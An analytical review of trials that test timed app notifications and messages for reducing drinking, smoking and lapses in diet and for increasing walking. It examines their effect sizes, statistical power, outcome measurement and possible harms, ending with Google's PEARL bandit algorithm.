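No common device counts drinks the way a wristband counts steps, and nothing records when someone resists a dessert. Researchers who randomize prompts about drinking, smoking and eating have therefore mostly measured actions that should come before the change they want, such as opening an app or doing a coping exercise. In the most complete of these trials, a notification more than tripled the chance that people opened the alcohol app Drink Less, but the trial could not show whether they drank less.

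### A notification at 8 pm

Drink Less is a free iPhone app with a diary for drinks and mood, tools for setting goals and a game meant to weaken the pull of alcohol. Its standard version sends a reminder at 11 am every day to fill in the diary. For the micro-randomized trial in *Notifications to Improve Engagement With an Alcohol Reduction App*, Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2020) chose 8 pm because records from 19,233 earlier users showed that, outside the hour after the reminder, people used the app most in the evening. Evenings are also when people with a history of harmful drinking are most vulnerable. The team used only one decision point a day to avoid asking people twice to fill in the same diary.

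The results appear in Bell, Garnett and colleagues (2023), *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App*. The participants were UK adults who had just downloaded the app, wanted to drink less and had scores on a standard screening test that indicated excessive drinking. Every evening for 30 days, 349 users each had a 30% chance of getting the usual message, a 30% chance of getting one of 30 new messages and a 40% chance of getting nothing. The new messages recommended particular parts of the app, for example "Setting a doable goal can help you drink less."

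Users opened the app between 8 and 9 pm on 13.1% of evenings with the usual message, 12.2% of evenings with a new one and 3.6% of evenings with none. After adjustment for age, earlier use and other factors, a notification made opening the app 3.5 times as likely (95% CI 2.9 to 4.3). Over the 24 hours to 8 pm the next day, about 35% of users opened it with a notification and 28% without one, and the adjusted ratio was only 1.26.

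Every 100 notifications produced about nine extra openings in the first hour but fewer than seven extra days with any use, so roughly a quarter of the extra evening openings replaced one that would have come later anyway. Each user got about 18 notifications in the month. At that rate, the notifications gave the average user only about one extra day of use.

Bell and colleagues found no significant fading of the effect. The ratio started at 3.85 and changed by an estimated factor of 0.993 a day, which would bring it to about 3.1 by day 30. The interval for that daily factor runs from 0.975 to 1.012, so the ratio could have halved over the month or grown by 40%. The trial was too small to narrow this range. It recruited 598 people instead of the planned 2,000, partly because 40% of users did not consent and another trial of the app was about to start. The data did rule out the steep decline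 the team had planned for, a factor of 0.911 a day, which would have halved the effect in about a week.

This looks better than HeartSteps, where the effect of a walking suggestion seems to have disappeared within about a month. But the ratio can stay steady while the number of extra openings falls sharply. In an invented example, people open the app in the first week on 8% of evenings without a notification and 28% of evenings with one. By the fourth week, many have lost interest, and the figures are 2% and 7%. The ratio is 3.5 both times, but 100 notifications now produce five extra openings instead of 20. The number of extra openings probably fell somewhat in Drink Less too, because about two thirds of users had stopped using the app by day 23.

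The new messages were also a test of whether varying the wording could offset the loss of novelty. They worked no better overall than the usual sentence. Their effect appeared to decline more slowly, by 0.3% a day rather than 1.1%, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What an opened app is worth

Bell and colleagues also randomly assigned users to two smaller groups for the whole month. One group got the usual message at 11 am every day, and the other got no notifications. They counted a user as having abandoned the app on the first of seven consecutive days without use.

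| Notification policy | Users | Median days until abandonment | Median sessions in 30 days | Median session length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual message daily at 11 am | 120 | 11 | 10.5 | 36 seconds |
| Random mix at 8 pm | 349 | 11 | 9 | 35 seconds |
| No notifications | 97 | 7 | 6 | 43 seconds |

Time to abandonment did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .42). Four extra days of use would matter for an app that people keep for about a week, but each of the two smaller groups had far fewer than the 400 people the team wanted. The trial therefore does not settle whether notifications keep people using the app. It does show that a 3.5-fold effect at 8 pm does not guarantee a visible effect on use over the month.

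The link between using the app and drinking less is weaker still. The main outcome counted any opening of the app, however short, so a user who glanced at the dashboard and kept drinking counted as a success. Sessions were slightly longer without notifications, perhaps because people who open an app unprompted have a reason to. Abandonment is also ambiguous, since users may delete Drink Less because they have cut down and no longer need it or because they have given up trying.

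Bell and colleagues decided against using the drinks that people recorded in the diary because they judged these entries too noisy to represent drinking over time. Many were missing, and some users filled in several days at once.

A somewhat fuller diary would still have been hard to use, because the notification asks people to fill it in. Suppose a notification has no effect on drinking but makes people 1.26 times as likely to record what they drank. If researchers treat blank days as days without alcohol, they will wrongly find that people drink 26% more after notifications. Leaving out the blank days avoids this error only if people drink about the same on the days they skip as on the days they record, which is doubtful. When a prompt changes how much people report, researchers need to measure the behaviour in a way that doesn't depend on the prompt.

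Engagement can be the right outcome for an app that exists to collect data. Qian and colleagues describe one such app, SARA (Substance Abuse Research Assistant), which asks young people who binge drink or use marijuana to complete a survey every evening. Its trial tested ways to keep them answering, because completed surveys are the result its designers want. In Drink Less, opening the app is only a step towards the intended result.

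### Stress, strategies and urges in smokers

Two trials with smokers used outcomes more closely related to smoking. Sense2Stop randomized prompts to do a stress-management exercise in stressed and calm minutes. Its main outcome is stress over the next two hours. Battalio and colleagues planned to use the cStress algorithm to label each of those 120 minutes as probably stressed, probably not stressed or physically active. Reducing stress would be a more meaningful result than getting someone to open an app, but it would help people quit only if stress was making them smoke.

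The secondary outcome is smoking in the same two hours, which is hard to measure even with a chest band and two wrist sensors. In one part of the protocol, Battalio and colleagues plan to count every cigarette a participant reports and discard any that only the puffMarker detector picks up. In another, they plan to count only cigarettes that appear in both records. Under either rule, cigarettes that participants don't report are left out of the analysis. Participants earned 50 cents for each survey, and reporting a cigarette could trigger one, so the app limited these surveys to three or four a day to avoid rewarding smoking.

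Battalio and colleagues published the protocol in 2021, and no paper on the effect of the prompts appears to have followed. A null result would be hard to interpret, because no method existed at the time for calculating how many participants this design needed. The team chose 75 because earlier sensor studies had used up to about that many.

The MARS trial compared easy coping strategies with more effortful ones. It enrolled 114 smokers and ended in October 2023, according to the registry entry on Tundra Space's *Project MARS*. An easy prompt might tell a stressed smoker to drink a tall glass of water. The more effortful prompts recommended one of five mindfulness or cognitive exercises in the app. In November 2025, Zhang and colleagues listed the main results paper as still under review, so the available figures come from papers about statistical methods.

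One of these papers, *Data integration methods for micro-randomized trials* (Huch, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024), combined preliminary data from 97 MARS participants with data from 68 people in a similar study. Prompts increased the time people spent on the app's activities in the hour after each randomization. The increase was more than twice as large among people who had answered the app's latest two-question survey as among those who had not. People who answer a survey probably have the phone in hand and a moment to spare, so this result fits the idea of receptivity. But the researchers did not randomize who answered, and these people may differ in other ways, such as how much they want to quit.

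Huch and colleagues demonstrated their method using time spent in the app, which is another measure of engagement. This measure would be particularly poor for comparing the two kinds of strategy, because drinking a glass of water takes no time in the app.

The trial's own main outcome is better. An hour after each randomization, MARS asks participants whether they have used any strategy, including ones that did not come from the app, so the outcome doesn't change if a prompt merely replaces something they would have done anyway. But the first question asks about the tip the app most recently recommended, and someone who has just received a tip may say yes to be agreeable. Answers were also missing after 1,337 of the 3,860 randomizations (35%), and people were least likely to answer in the last two-hour block of the day.

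Two other gaps in the data could affect the comparison of easy and effortful prompts. At 42% of decision points, the phone lacked data on whether the participant was driving or had switched on privacy mode. MARS randomized at those moments anyway, so some prompts may have reached people who couldn't respond, which would make both kinds look weaker. The second gap affects only the easy prompts, which the app was supposed to match to people's answers about their mood and access to cigarettes. It sent 37% of them in a generic version because people hadn't answered. If the effortful exercises turn out to work better, the missing answers may be part of the reason.

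A third option is to measure the urge itself, as Thrul and colleagues are doing in their trial of messages triggered by location. Urges are common among people trying to quit, so most prompts will arrive when there is an urge to reduce. But this measure may favour messages that distract people from the urge over messages that ask them to accept it. A smoker can accept an urge and not smoke, as advised, and still report a strong urge 15 minutes later.

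Thrul and colleagues had enrolled 58 of their planned 160 participants by June 2025. An earlier test, *Micro-randomized pilot trial of an app-based smoking urge reduction intervention* (2025), showed that the technology could work. Four of its eight participants cut their smoking by at least half, but such a small group provides very weak evidence that the messages helped. The team also excluded ten people whose phones were outside the United States and who had apparently enrolled fraudulently.

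### Counting cigarettes that nobody smoked

Unlike a prompt to take a walk, a prompt that helps someone not to smoke works by preventing an action, and a person who has just quit gets through most two-hour periods without a cigarette anyway. If she would smoke in 5% of them, even a perfect prompt could prevent smoking in only five of every 100 periods. The chance of opening an app can change much more, since it starts near zero and can rise a long way.

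This makes a large difference to the size of a trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many moments with a prompt, and the same number without:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The formula treats every moment as independent, which is not quite true when one person contributes many moments, but it is good enough for a comparison. Only the first row below uses real results.

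| Outcome | Without a prompt | With a prompt | Total moments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening Drink Less within an hour | 3.6% | 12.6% | 280 |
| Smoking within two hours (invented) | 5% | 4% | 13,500 |
| Breaking a diet after a high-risk warning (invented) | 35% | 28% | 1,400 |

Preventing one in five lapses would be an excellent result for a short message. For the case in the second row, detecting that effect would take about 13,500 randomized moments, more than five times the 2,523 that were enough to answer the main question in MARS. A team with a hundred volunteers and ten days therefore has a strong reason to measure strategies, stress or app use instead. That choice is reasonable, but the trial can then meet its own goals without showing whether the prompts prevent smoking.

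The length of the measurement period causes another difficulty. Suppose a prompt at 7 pm persuades someone to put off a cigarette until 9:30. A trial that measures only the next two hours records a success. The success may be real, because cravings usually pass within 20 minutes and the person might end up not smoking at all. But if they smoke just as much by bedtime, the prompt has only delayed the cigarette. Measuring the whole evening would reveal this, but the result would also reflect many other influences and perhaps several later prompts. Walking trials face the same problem when people make up for a prompted walk by walking less later, but a wristband still counts steps at bedtime, while a smoker may have stopped answering surveys by then.

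People also have more reason to hide a cigarette than a missed walk. A prompt that reminds someone of her promise to quit might make her less willing to admit breaking it. She would then report fewer cigarettes after prompts even if she smoked the same number. Drink Less could have the opposite bias, because its notifications encourage people to record their drinks. Errors in self-reports could therefore make a prompt look better or worse than it is.

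### Breaking a diet, and meeting a daily goal

One way to make the problem smaller is to randomize only when a lapse is likely, as in the third row of the table. In Goldstein and colleagues' trial of dietary lapses, an app randomizes only when it predicts a lapse before the next survey. The participants are adults with overweight or obesity and at least one risk factor for heart disease. They follow an online weight-loss program for three months and use the app, which includes OnTrack's surveys and lapse predictions, for six months.

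The 35% in the table is a rough estimate for these moments. It assumes one warning a day and three or four lapses a week, of which the algorithm predicts 70%. Preventing one in five lapses is then about ten times easier to detect than in the smoking example. The trial needs more moments than the table suggests because it divides them among six options, but the planned 159 participants, with more than 100 randomizations each, should provide plenty, at about 16,000. The trial can't show what a prompt would do before the lapses that the algorithm fails to predict.

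The six options also separate warning people from advising them, which most trials combine. The app may do nothing, send a generic alert that the risk of a lapse is high, or offer one of four kinds of short interactive lesson, usually a video of three to five minutes: education about diet, building confidence, strengthening motivation or improving self-control. If the lessons work and the alert doesn't, the advice matters. If the alert works as well as the lessons, people only need to know that they are at risk, and the app can send them one sentence instead of a lesson.

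The main outcome still depends on what people report in their next survey, and a lesson on how small lapses add to the day's calories could distort it. Someone who learns this may start reporting the handful of crisps she previously ignored, so her recorded lapses would go up even if her eating stayed the same or improved. As a partial check, Goldstein and colleagues have participants wear a wrist monitor for three two-week periods to estimate how many bites they take, how fast they eat and for how long. The monitor doesn't depend on what people consider a lapse, but it counts bites of salad and bites of cake the same.

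Recruitment began in April 2021. A registry copy on PlainTrial lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, with 204 participants, more than originally planned. No paper with its results appears to be out yet, so it is unknown whether a prompt at one of these moments prevents a lapse.

*Outcomes of a pilot microrandomized trial of just-in-time adaptive intervention messages* (Valle, Nezami and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week pilot, called Nudge, that tested whether seven types of message helped young adults in a mobile weight-loss program meet daily behaviour goals. With a daily goal, researchers look for something a person achieves rather than a lapse she avoids. The goal also covers the whole day, so a benefit at noon that disappears by evening won't count. But a single message is a small influence on a whole day, and a person can meet her behaviour goals without losing weight.

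The 52 participants in Nudge were about 35% less likely to read a message for each additional goal they had not yet met when it arrived. People who are having a bad day may avoid reminders of it, in which case the people who most need the messages don't read them. The time of day may also explain the pattern, since people have met fewer of their goals in the morning, when they may be too busy to read. Randomizing the hour at which messages arrive would help separate the two explanations. Valle and colleagues have since designed a full-scale trial, described in *Promoting adherence to weight-related behaviors in young adults* (2026).

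## Do prompts ever make things worse?

A prompt could backfire in several ways, making people smoke, drink or sit more than they would have without it. A message about cigarettes could set off the craving it is meant to relieve. A program could increase the behaviour directly, for instance by making people feel they have it under control. Answering the surveys that supply the program with data could itself change behaviour. Frequent messages could irritate people until they ignore or delete the app.

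Randomized evidence on all four is thin. None of it shows that prompts timed to a person's state increase smoking or drinking, but most of the trials could have detected only a large effect.

### Cravings set off by a message

A message about smoking reminds its reader of smoking, so a program with many false alarms will remind people of cigarettes when they weren't thinking about them. One StopWatch user complained of this.

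In *Smoking cessation supported by a smartphone app*, Hope, Naughton and Notley (2025) interviewed 15 people who had been given Quit Sense, the app that sends advice in places where a person used to smoke. One man found it useful while preparing to quit but stopped using it on his quit day. The app had advised him to throw away anything that reminded him of smoking, and he decided that this included the app. But he also recalled getting a "really useful tip" on his way to work, in a message telling him he was somewhere he usually smoked. The article reports no case of a message setting off a craving.

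That is only weak reassurance. Even if the researchers had picked 15 users at random, asked each about such cravings and found none, the true share of users affected could still be as high as 18%. The interview topics they list include the timing of messages and the kinds people liked least, but not whether a message had made anyone want to smoke. Nine of the 15 had quit, whereas only about a fifth of everyone assigned to the app had quit at six weeks, so the interviews probably underrepresented people who found that the messages made quitting harder.

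Horvath, Pittman and colleagues (2024) measured craving more directly in *Smartband-based smoking detection and real-time brief mindfulness intervention*. They texted smokers a two-minute mindfulness exercise at times when each person was likely to smoke, and asked them to rate their craving before and after it. Craving fell by an average of 0.58 points on a ten-point scale. But people gave the first rating after the text had arrived, so if the text itself raised their craving, the fall might only be that increase wearing off. In about a third of the exercises people started, their craving was below the middle of the scale, so many texts reached people who had no strong urge to smoke.

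To find out whether a message causes craving, researchers need ratings from comparable moments without one. The Florida trial of sensor-triggered prompts had such ratings and found no significant difference in craving, but its main analysis covered only 16 people. The evidence about surveys is somewhat better. *Impact of Ecological Momentary Assessment Participation on Short-Term Smoking Cessation* (Wiseman, Budenz and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by McCarthy and colleagues that randomly assigned people who wanted to quit to answer surveys either once or six times a day. Those who answered six times a day reported less craving, anger and anxiety, and quit rates after two weeks did not differ between the groups. So frequent reminders of smoking don't seem to raise craving on average, though they might for some people. The trial by Thrul and colleagues, which compares advice about an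 urge with a thank-you note, should show whether such advice makes the urge stronger.

### The app whose users drank more often

A Swedish trial by Gajecki, Berman and colleagues (2014), *Mobile phone brief intervention applications for risky alcohol use among university students*, found an actual increase in the unwanted behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned 1,932 students with risky drinking habits to one of two apps or to no app. Promillekoll, developed by Sweden's state alcohol monopoly, estimates users' blood alcohol level from the drinks they enter and warns them if the next drink would take it above 0.06%. PartyPlanner, which the researchers built, makes a similar estimate and lets users plan an evening's drinking, then compare the plan with what happened.

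Neither app is a just-in-time intervention. The researchers sent a link and told students to use the app when they drank, but sent no further prompts. Promillekoll can respond during an evening out only if the user opens it and enters a drink.

Seven weeks later, students who had used Promillekoll reported drinking on 2.36 occasions a week, up from 2.24, while the control group's figure fell from 2.29 to 2.15. The difference between these changes, about one extra drinking occasion a month, was significant (p = 0.001) even under the strict threshold the team used to allow for multiple comparisons. Drinks per week and binges did not increase significantly relative to the control group.

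Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but selection plausibly could. From the Promillekoll group, the analysis included only students who said they had used the app. Students who hardly drank during those seven weeks had little reason to open it, so the analysis would tend to leave out that group's lightest drinkers while keeping those in the control group. This could make app users appear to drink more often even if the app had no effect. The team adjusted for how many times people used the app, but that number also depends partly on how often they drank. When the researchers compared everyone by assigned group, which avoids this problem, they found no significant differences.

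Gajecki and colleagues suggest that users may have relied on the app to keep them safe and so gone out more often. They also speculate that men might have competed over their blood alcohol readings, although the app displays nothing above 0.08%. When they analysed men and women separately, only the men showed a significant increase. *Mobile Phone Apps for University Students With Hazardous Alcohol Use* (Berman, Gajecki and colleagues, 2015), the protocol for two further trials, describes the result as an increase among men. But a significant result in only one sex doesn't establish that the sexes differ.

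The trial is a good reason to check whether a drinking app increases drinking, but it is weak evidence that Promillekoll did. It also can't show what effect a timed prompt would have.

### When the question is the intervention

Answering questions about drinking may help people cut down, but it could also make heavy drinking seem normal or make people feel they are already dealing with the problem. Brian Suffoletto, an emergency physician in Pittsburgh, tested this with text messages in a pilot with 45 young adults whom emergency departments had identified as hazardous drinkers (*Mobile phone text-message–based drinking brief interventions for young adults*, 2012). One group answered weekly texts about their drinking and got feedback and help setting goals. Another answered the questions but got no feedback, and a third was a control group.

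*Mobile Delivery of Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorders*, a review, reports that heavy drinking days rose by 1.8 a month in the group that only answered questions and fell by 1.1 in the control group. With only about 15 people in each group, that 2.9-day gap could be due to chance. In planning a later trial, the team assumed that individual changes in binge days would have a standard deviation of four to five days. With that much variation, two groups of 15 would differ by 2.9 days or more in roughly one trial in ten, even if the questions had no effect.

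The later trial, reported in *An Interactive Text Message Intervention to Reduce Binge Drinking in Young Adults* (Suffoletto, Kristan and colleagues, 2015), had 765 participants, 196 of whom only answered questions. This group got a text every Sunday for 12 weeks asking for the most drinks they had had on any occasion that weekend. At three months, just after the texts ended, they had an estimated 7% more binge drinking days than the control group, with an upper confidence limit of 21%. At nine months they had 4% fewer (95% CI 17% fewer to 11% more). The large increase in the pilot was probably due to chance, although the later trial doesn't rule out a small one.

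The group that also got feedback, and a text each Thursday about limiting their weekend drinking, had 31% fewer binge days than the control group at nine months, after adjusting for differences at the start. The texts were sent on a fixed schedule rather than in response to the person's state, so this was not a JITAI either. Unusually for this field, the participants weren't seeking treatment for their drinking. However, 45% did not complete the nine-month survey, and those who dropped out had been heavier drinkers at the start.

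The quitSTART trial by Wiseman and colleagues suggests a larger harm. quitSTART is a free quit-smoking app from the US National Cancer Institute. For two weeks, it prompts users three times a day, at partly random times, to answer a survey about their craving, mood and smoking, and sends a tailored message after each answer. All 152 participants got these prompts and could earn up to $50. In one group, part of that money depended on how many surveys they answered. The other group could use the app however they liked.

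| | Paid to answer | Not paid to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average surveys answered, out of 42 | 13.3 | 4.7 |
| No smoking in the past seven days, at 2 weeks | 6 of 67 (9%) | 14 of 69 (20%) |
| No smoking in the past seven days, at 4 weeks | 11 of 63 (17%) | 26 of 71 (37%) |
| No smoking in the past four weeks, at 4 weeks | 5 of 63 (8%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

The four-week difference in seven-day abstinence was significant before adjustment (p = 0.01), but the groups already differed at enrolment. The team randomized 572 people before asking for consent, then sent each group a consent form with its own payment plan, and only 152 enrolled. People in the unpaid group were more likely to smoke only on some days (13% against 3%) and to use other tobacco products (43% against 26%), and both kinds of smoker did better at quitting in this trial. After adjustment, the odds ratio for the paid group was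 0.51, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.19. The estimate is still in the direction of harm, but the interval includes a small benefit.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the money. Wiseman and colleagues suggest that the paid group may have concentrated on completing surveys instead of quitting. They also mention reactance, which is resistance to feeling that someone is restricting your freedom, but they did not measure it. The payment scheme could also have discouraged people. It paid for surveys only if a person answered at least half of them, and participants answered under a third on average, so many probably earned nothing for them. People who reported their cigarettes more often may also have remembered them better, and so been less likely to claim a smoke-free week at the end.

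In Quit Sense, by contrast, the questions seem to have helped some people. Several told Hope and colleagues that having to log each cigarette before their quit date made them smoke less. For some, logging turned an automatic habit into a decision, while others smoked less because logging was a nuisance. One man said he would think, "I'm not going to go for one because I'd have to report it." The nuisance could also lead people to smoke without logging. We can't tell from the interviews how often either happened, because there was no comparison group that didn't log.

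### Seventeen exercises a day

The wristband study by Horvath and colleagues illustrates how a program can send too many messages. For the first three weeks, the band detected cigarettes from arm movements, vibrated and asked the wearer to confirm each one. From day 21, each detected cigarette also triggered a text with an exercise in paying attention to the experience of smoking. From day 28, the program added exercises for coping with craving. Every five minutes, it checked whether the wearer had tended to smoke around that time of day during the first three weeks. If so, it sent an exercise, unless it had sent one in the past 45 minutes.

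The participants smoked about 19 cigarettes a day before the program, so it used three weeks of data to mark much of the day as risky. With at least 45 minutes between exercises, a 16-hour day has room for about 21, and the program sent an average of 16.6, which made it close to a timer.

People completed 8% of these exercises, a little over one a day. Of those who answered the final survey, 62% said the exercises came too often, and 45% said the same of the ones triggered by smoking, even though those averaged fewer than three a day. Both figures may be too low, because 20 of the 115 people who started using the band did not answer the survey.

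Participants rated 82% of the coping exercises they completed as at least moderately helpful. But someone annoyed by a text is unlikely to listen to a two-minute recording and then rate it, so the ratings come mostly from moments when the exercise was welcome. In the final survey, participants were less positive about whether the exercises had helped.

People who were irritated mostly ignored the exercises rather than leaving the study. About 82% of those who started stayed until the end, but the researchers paid them for wearing the band and for finishing, and ordinary users would not have that incentive. Average smoking fell from 18.6 to 9.4 cigarettes a day, so there is no sign that the texts backfired, but the study had no comparison group to show what would have happened without them.

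Only a trial that randomly assigns some people to no messages can show whether messages make people quit. In the Drink Less trial, users who got no notifications stopped using the app slightly sooner, if anything, than users who got them. This is mildly reassuring about sending one message a day, but it is weak evidence about sending 17 a day.

Some people also leave because they feel ashamed. One Quit Sense user told Hope and colleagues that she disengaged after she started smoking again and "felt bad and embarrassed". Another was embarrassed at having to report her cigarettes and felt that someone was watching over her, but smoked less as a result. Using accountability to help people quit therefore risks losing those who relapse, who may need help the most.

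### Can an average gain hide people who do worse?

If a message adds 60 steps for two thirds of people and removes 60 for the rest, the average is a gain of 20 steps. A trial would report that the message works, even though a third of its users would walk more without it.

Hojjatinia, Hojjatinia and colleagues, in *Person-Specific Dose-Finding for a Digital Messaging Intervention to Promote Physical Activity* (2021), looked for this by modelling each person separately. For six months, 45 inactive adults under 30 wore a Fitbit and got up to six messages a day at random times. The messages encouraged them to move more or to sit less, or were just inspirational quotes. For each person, the researchers fitted a model of the form

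stepsₜ = a₀ + Σ aᵢ × stepsₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bⱼᵢ × messageⱼ,ₜ₋ᵢ + noise

Each t is a 15-minute period. The first sum covers the person's steps in the previous five periods, and the second covers messages of each type j sent in the current period or the previous five. The researchers then simulated a single message and added up the extra steps the model predicted. According to these models, about one person in three would walk less after one of the activity messages, although the average effect of those messages was positive.

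Some of that variation must be chance, and the published figures give an idea of how much. The numbers of messages per person in this table are estimates, calculated by dividing each type's total equally among the 45 people and assuming that 72% of each type came on weekdays, the same share as overall.

| Message and day | Messages per person | Average effect, steps | Standard deviation between people |
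|---|---|---|---|
| Move more, weekday | 131 | +17 | 93 |
| Sit less, weekday | 134 | +31 | 91 |
| Quote, weekday | 68 | +21 | 115 |
| Move more, weekend | 51 | +48 | 165 |
| Sit less, weekend | 52 | +54 | 164 |
| Quote, weekend | 26 | −12 | 224 |

Even if everyone responded identically, the estimates would differ because people's steps vary for other reasons. The spread of the estimates would shrink with the square root of the number of messages, so it should be about 2.2 times as large with 26 messages as with 131. The actual ratio is 2.4. All six standard deviations are roughly what chance would produce if the steps after a message varied by 950 to 1,200 for unrelated reasons, which is plausible over a couple of hours. This calculation is rough and doesn't rule out real differences between people, but the models don't establish that a third of people walk less because of the messages.

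A second analysis of the same people, *Motivational Message Framing Effects on Physical Activity Dynamics* (Lee, Hojjatinia and colleagues, 2023), gives another reason for caution. It regrouped the activity messages by whether they appealed to feelings or to health benefits and planning. The quotes stayed in their own category, yet their estimated weekday effect rose from 21 steps to 52 with slightly different data processing. On weekdays, messages about feelings worked best for 36% of people, those about health and planning for 27%, and quotes for 36%. Picking each person's best type at random would give similar shares. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the study was probably too small to detect modest differences between message types.

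With six months of data, researchers could estimate each person's response from the first three months and check whether the people who appeared to walk less after messages did so again in the last three. A trial listed on DecenTrialz goes further by randomly assigning young adults to 12 months of messages chosen by a person-specific algorithm, messages sent at random, or no messages. If people respond differently, messages chosen by the algorithm should work better than random ones. Comparing both groups with the one that gets no messages will also show whether either approach makes people less active.

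### Why a trial can miss harm

The people a program harms may be the ones who stop providing data. Suppose an app makes 20 of its 100 users drink more, and half of those 20 leave the study while everyone else stays. The researchers will see an increase in 10 of the remaining 90 users, or 11%, instead of 20%. In the Swedish trial, 39% of students assigned to PartyPlanner did not answer the final survey, compared with 23% of the control group, and the PartyPlanner dropouts had been heavier drinkers at the start. Gajecki and colleagues recognize that these dropouts could have made PartyPlanner look better than it was. The trial could not have detected any increase in drinking that PartyPlanner caused among the students who left.

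Micro-randomized trials can also miss harm that lasts from one prompt to the next, because their moments without a prompt fall between other prompts. If 17 messages a day keep someone thinking about cigarettes from morning to night, her craving will be higher in the hours without a message too. Comparing hours with and without messages could then show no difference, even though the program has made her whole day harder. Detecting this requires a group that gets no messages, or at least long, randomly assigned breaks from them.

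Researchers also tend to plan their trials around expected benefits. Gajecki and colleagues predicted less drinking, and Wiseman and colleagues predicted more quitting. Outcomes like these can still reveal an increase in drinking or smoking, but not shame, annoyance or a craving set off by a message. Hojjatinia and colleagues borrowed dose-finding from drug development but assumed that activity messages carried little risk, so they looked for the smallest effective dose rather than the dose at which side effects begin. Trials that already randomize each prompt could add a useful safety check with almost no extra work by comparing how often people silence or delete the app in the hour after a prompt and in the hour after a decision not to send one.

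Even a harm that researchers measure can be too small for their trial to detect. In *Personalized Mobile App–Based Messaging and Step Tracking for Improving Walking Behavior*, a 12-week randomized trial, people who got personalized messages walked an estimated 6,200 fewer steps a week than the control group. The difference was not significant (p = .20), and much of it was already there in the first week, so the messages may not have caused it. But the rough 95% interval runs from 15,700 fewer steps a week to 3,300 more, so the result doesn't rule out a loss of more than 2,000 steps a day.

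Trials need far more people to detect harm when the outcome is rarer. If 10% of smokers would quit without a program and only 8% with it, a trial would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. The quitSTART trial had fewer than 80 in each group, and Smart-T had fewer than 230. Trials of several thousand people are realistic mainly for companies and health services whose apps already have that many users.

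## Trials of algorithms that learn whom to prompt, when and how

In 2024, Google randomized 13,463 Fitbit users in PEARL (Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning), a trial of an algorithm that picks each day's message using the results of earlier ones. People who got the algorithm's messages walked about 296 more steps a day in the first month than people who got none, and 210 more in the second. Messages chosen at random or based on a survey had no clear effect. But by the second month, the algorithm's lead over the other messages was too small for even a trial this large to confirm.

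### How PEARL picked a message

PEARL's algorithm is a contextual bandit. It takes in data about the situation, picks an action, receives a score called the reward, and uses the score to adjust its later choices. The term "bandit" comes from the problem of a gambler who must find which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best without wasting too much money on the others. "Contextual" means that the best choice can depend on the situation.

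*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) lists the data PEARL had about each user. Some of it stayed the same, such as age, education, steps before the study and answers to 20 survey questions about barriers to exercise. The rest changed, including the day of the week, the past week's messages and ratings, and whether the person's steps were rising or falling. The list doesn't include where people were or what they were doing. The program also made each day's choice by 5 am, so a message at 3 pm couldn't reflect anything that had happened that day.

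The algorithm chose from 12 actions, each combining one of six themes with one of two times of day, 6 am or 3 pm. The themes were ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, the benefits of exercise, and making exercise a priority. The program then drew a message at random from the chosen theme's stock. The six themes had about 155 messages in all.

The reward compared the person's steps over the next 24 hours with what they usually walked before the study:

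reward = (steps in the 24 hours after the message − usual steps) ÷ usual steps

If someone who usually walks 5,000 steps walks 5,500 after a message, the algorithm receives a reward of 0.1. It receives 0.2 for the same 500 extra steps from someone who usually walks 2,500, so it gains most by getting the least active people to walk more. The measurement periods can also overlap. If a message at 3 pm is followed by one at 6 am the next day, the last nine hours of the first message's 24-hour measurement period come after the second message.

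A bandit that always picked the action with the best record could settle too early on one that had merely been lucky. PEARL therefore mixed its best guess with random choices, a method called epsilon-greedy. It seems to have followed its best guess on 70% or 80% of days and picked evenly among the 12 actions on the rest. (The paper's definition implies the reverse, but its remark that a lower setting means more random choices fits only this reading.)

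Each week, the team retrained the algorithm on data from everyone in its group. They reweighted the old data to estimate how well a new version would do without trying it out. For example, if the old version sent morning planning messages to a certain kind of user on 5% of days and the new one would do so on 50%, they counted each day with such a message ten times. This works only if the old version had some chance of picking every action, which is another reason for the random choices.

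### 210 extra steps, but compared with what?

For 60 days, one group got messages from the algorithm, one got random messages, one got messages based on the survey, and one got none. The table shows the differences between groups in how much their daily steps rose from the month before the study. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Difference in daily steps (95% CI) | Month 1 | Month 2 |
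|---|---|---|
| Algorithm vs no messages | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) |
| Algorithm vs random messages | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) |
| Algorithm vs survey-based messages | +238 (86 to 390) | +135 (−25 to 295) |
| Random vs no messages | +78 (−79 to 234) | +63 (−102 to 228) |
| Survey-based vs no messages | +58 (−97 to 212) | +75 (−87 to 237) |

The team had named four primary comparisons at two months: random messages against none, the algorithm against random messages, the survey against random messages, and the algorithm against the survey. None was significant. The earlier preprint, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025), gives p-values of .076 and .098 for the two comparisons closest to significance. Both rose to .195 after correction for making four comparisons.

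At two months, the difference between the algorithm and no messages did reach significance (p = .012), but this was not one of the four primary comparisons, and the team didn't correct the p-value for multiple testing. If it had been a fifth primary comparison, the same correction would have raised its p-value to about .06. The published abstract still lists it under the primary analyses, although the team acknowledges in the paper's conclusion that the primary outcome was not significant.

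I still think the algorithm probably helped a little. Its group did better than the other three in both months, and the first-month differences are hard to explain by chance. The trial doesn't settle whether the algorithm's advantage over random messages lasts longer than a month. With almost 2,000 people analysed in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 230 steps. If the true advantage is 147 steps, a trial would need about 4,800 people per group for the same chance of detecting it.

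It is also unclear whether the effect fades. In a model of steps over time, the algorithm's advantage over sending no messages shrank by 0.6 steps a day, with an interval from a loss of 3.4 to a gain of 2.2. Over 60 days, that ranges from losing almost the whole effect to adding 130 steps. Lee and colleagues point out that even this interval may be too narrow, because the model treats people as independent although the algorithm learned from their combined data.

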